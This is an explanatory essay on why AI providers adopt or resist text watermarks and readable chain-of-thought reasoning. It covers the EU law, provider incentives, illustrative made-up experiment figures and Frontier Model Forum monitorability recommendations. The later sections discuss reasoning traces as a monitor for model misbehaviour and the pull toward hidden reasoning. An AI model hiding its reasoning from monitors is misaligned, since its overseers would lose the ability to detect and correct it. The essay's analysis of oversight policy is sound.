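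Much of the benefit of a text watermark goes to people who don't pay the provider, such as teachers, editors and readers, while the watermark may expose paying customers' use of AI. OpenAI's surveys found strong support for watermarking among the public but considerable resistance among users. This suggests that watermarks will spread only when they benefit the providers that have to deploy them.

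A law can make developers watermark their models' text by fining them if they don't. It also creates demand for watermarks among business customers. Anthropic offers its detector to selected companies that must check marks on their own Claude outputs to comply with the Act, and OpenAI's API customers can switch the mark on for similar reasons. A watermark can also help a developer find out whether a competitor has trained a model on the developer's outputs, since a model trained on marked text can pick up the mark.

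If the argument is right, most providers will leave out a text watermark where the law doesn't require one. The United States has no federal requirement. California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, according to CEPA, and South Korea lets providers choose among watermarks, pop-ups and notices for most content. OpenAI's regional default fits this prediction, but Google's early use of SynthID-Text does not. Google may have expected its own benefits, such as recognising its models' text on the web, but this is a guess.

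The argument also explains why fixed formats spread without a law requiring them. The customer who loses some accuracy also gets an answer that their software can read.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A provider could separate the effect of a watermark on quality from the effect of knowing about it. Suppose it assigned users at random to one of three groups outside the EU, where it can still offer unmarked text, and measured how many returned the following month. With made-up results, the comparison might look like this:

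| Text | What users know | Users who return |
|---|---|---|
| unmarked | nothing about a watermark | 80% |
| marked | nothing about a watermark | 80% |
| marked | that the text is marked | 74% |

Here the watermark itself makes no difference, but telling people about it drives away 6% of all users. If lower quality were the cause, the drop would appear in the second row, before anyone knew about the watermark.

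Google has published a Gemini trial that comes close to comparing the first two rows. It measured ratings rather than return visits, but it found no significant difference, which makes a large quality effect unlikely. The third row is more relevant to the fear of losing users, and OpenAI's survey is only a rough substitute for it.

OpenAI can also compare ChatGPT's growth inside and outside the EU before and after it switched on the watermark. If use grew by 10% elsewhere and 7% in the EU, and the two had grown at the same rate until then, the watermark might have reduced growth by 3 percentage points. Usage by task could help explain the difference. A slowdown mainly in essays and cover letters would suggest that users feared their text would be identified as AI-generated. If the slowdown was mainly in work that nobody else reads, such as private notes, the more likely reason would be that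 the watermark made the output worse.

Anthropic added the watermark to its older models without replacing them, which allows another comparison. It could check whether customers outside the EU used these models less afterwards. It could also count how many developers changed the temperature, since doing so can make the watermark unreliable on some of these models. A sudden rise would suggest that some were trying to avoid the watermark, though developers also change the temperature for other reasons.

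The share of OpenAI's API customers who switch on textGrain would be harder to interpret. Most customers keep the default settings, so a low share wouldn't prove that they object to the mark. A higher share among customers with EU users would at least show that demand comes from the law.

### Readable reasoning without a mandate

Article 50(2) requires a model's output to be marked but does not require its reasoning to be readable, and neither do the other countries' marking rules that CEPA describes. Developers keep reasoning traces readable mainly to catch misbehaviour by their models. This benefits them directly, so they have more reason to preserve readable traces voluntarily than to watermark text.

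A developer also has a reason to give up written reasoning. If a model could reason more cheaply without words, a developer that kept written reasoning would pay more than its rivals for the same answers. The loss of performance would then be a competitive disadvantage, so these two explanations for slow adoption are largely the same.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature and publish evaluations of it. A developer might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum prefers designs in which a model needs to write out its reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until researchers have equally good ways to read a model's internal states.

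The Forum's recommendations on training and design apply only "all else equal", and it says other considerations may override them. Developers are most likely to follow them when hidden reasoning brings little gain. The recommendations may offer little protection, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI released it despite its lower monitorability, and could justify the release by the model's better overall record on safety and security rules.

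*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the trace's language is, how faithfully the trace reflects the model's reasoning, how much misbehaviour monitoring detects, and how much the trace helps the monitor. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one developer. The difficulty of measuring the indicators therefore can't fully explain the gaps.

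Disclosure would show developers whether their rivals were also keeping reasoning readable, but it wouldn't make anyone do so. To achieve that, developers could make a joint commitment, a government could require monitorable reasoning or buy only models that have it, or several governments could reach an agreement. Some supporters argue that the success of these measures depends on how much more efficient hidden reasoning turns out to be than readable reasoning.

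Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and would lose $2 billion in government contracts if it broke a commitment not to use hidden reasoning. If hidden reasoning needs 10% less computing, switching would save only $1 billion, so the developer would keep its commitment. If it needs only a third of the computing, switching would save $6.7 billion, giving the developer a strong reason to break its commitment. Governments would then need larger penalties, which might push the work to other countries. Nobody knows the real saving, because researchers haven't shown how much better a leading model would perform if it reasoned mostly without words.

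Outsiders also need to be able to check a commitment, but commercial providers usually publish only summaries of their models' reasoning. The Forum declines to recommend publishing the full traces, because public attention could push developers to tidy them up. *Transparency Disclosures* calls for third-party access instead. Evaluators who read the traces in confidence could check a developer's figures without creating that pressure.
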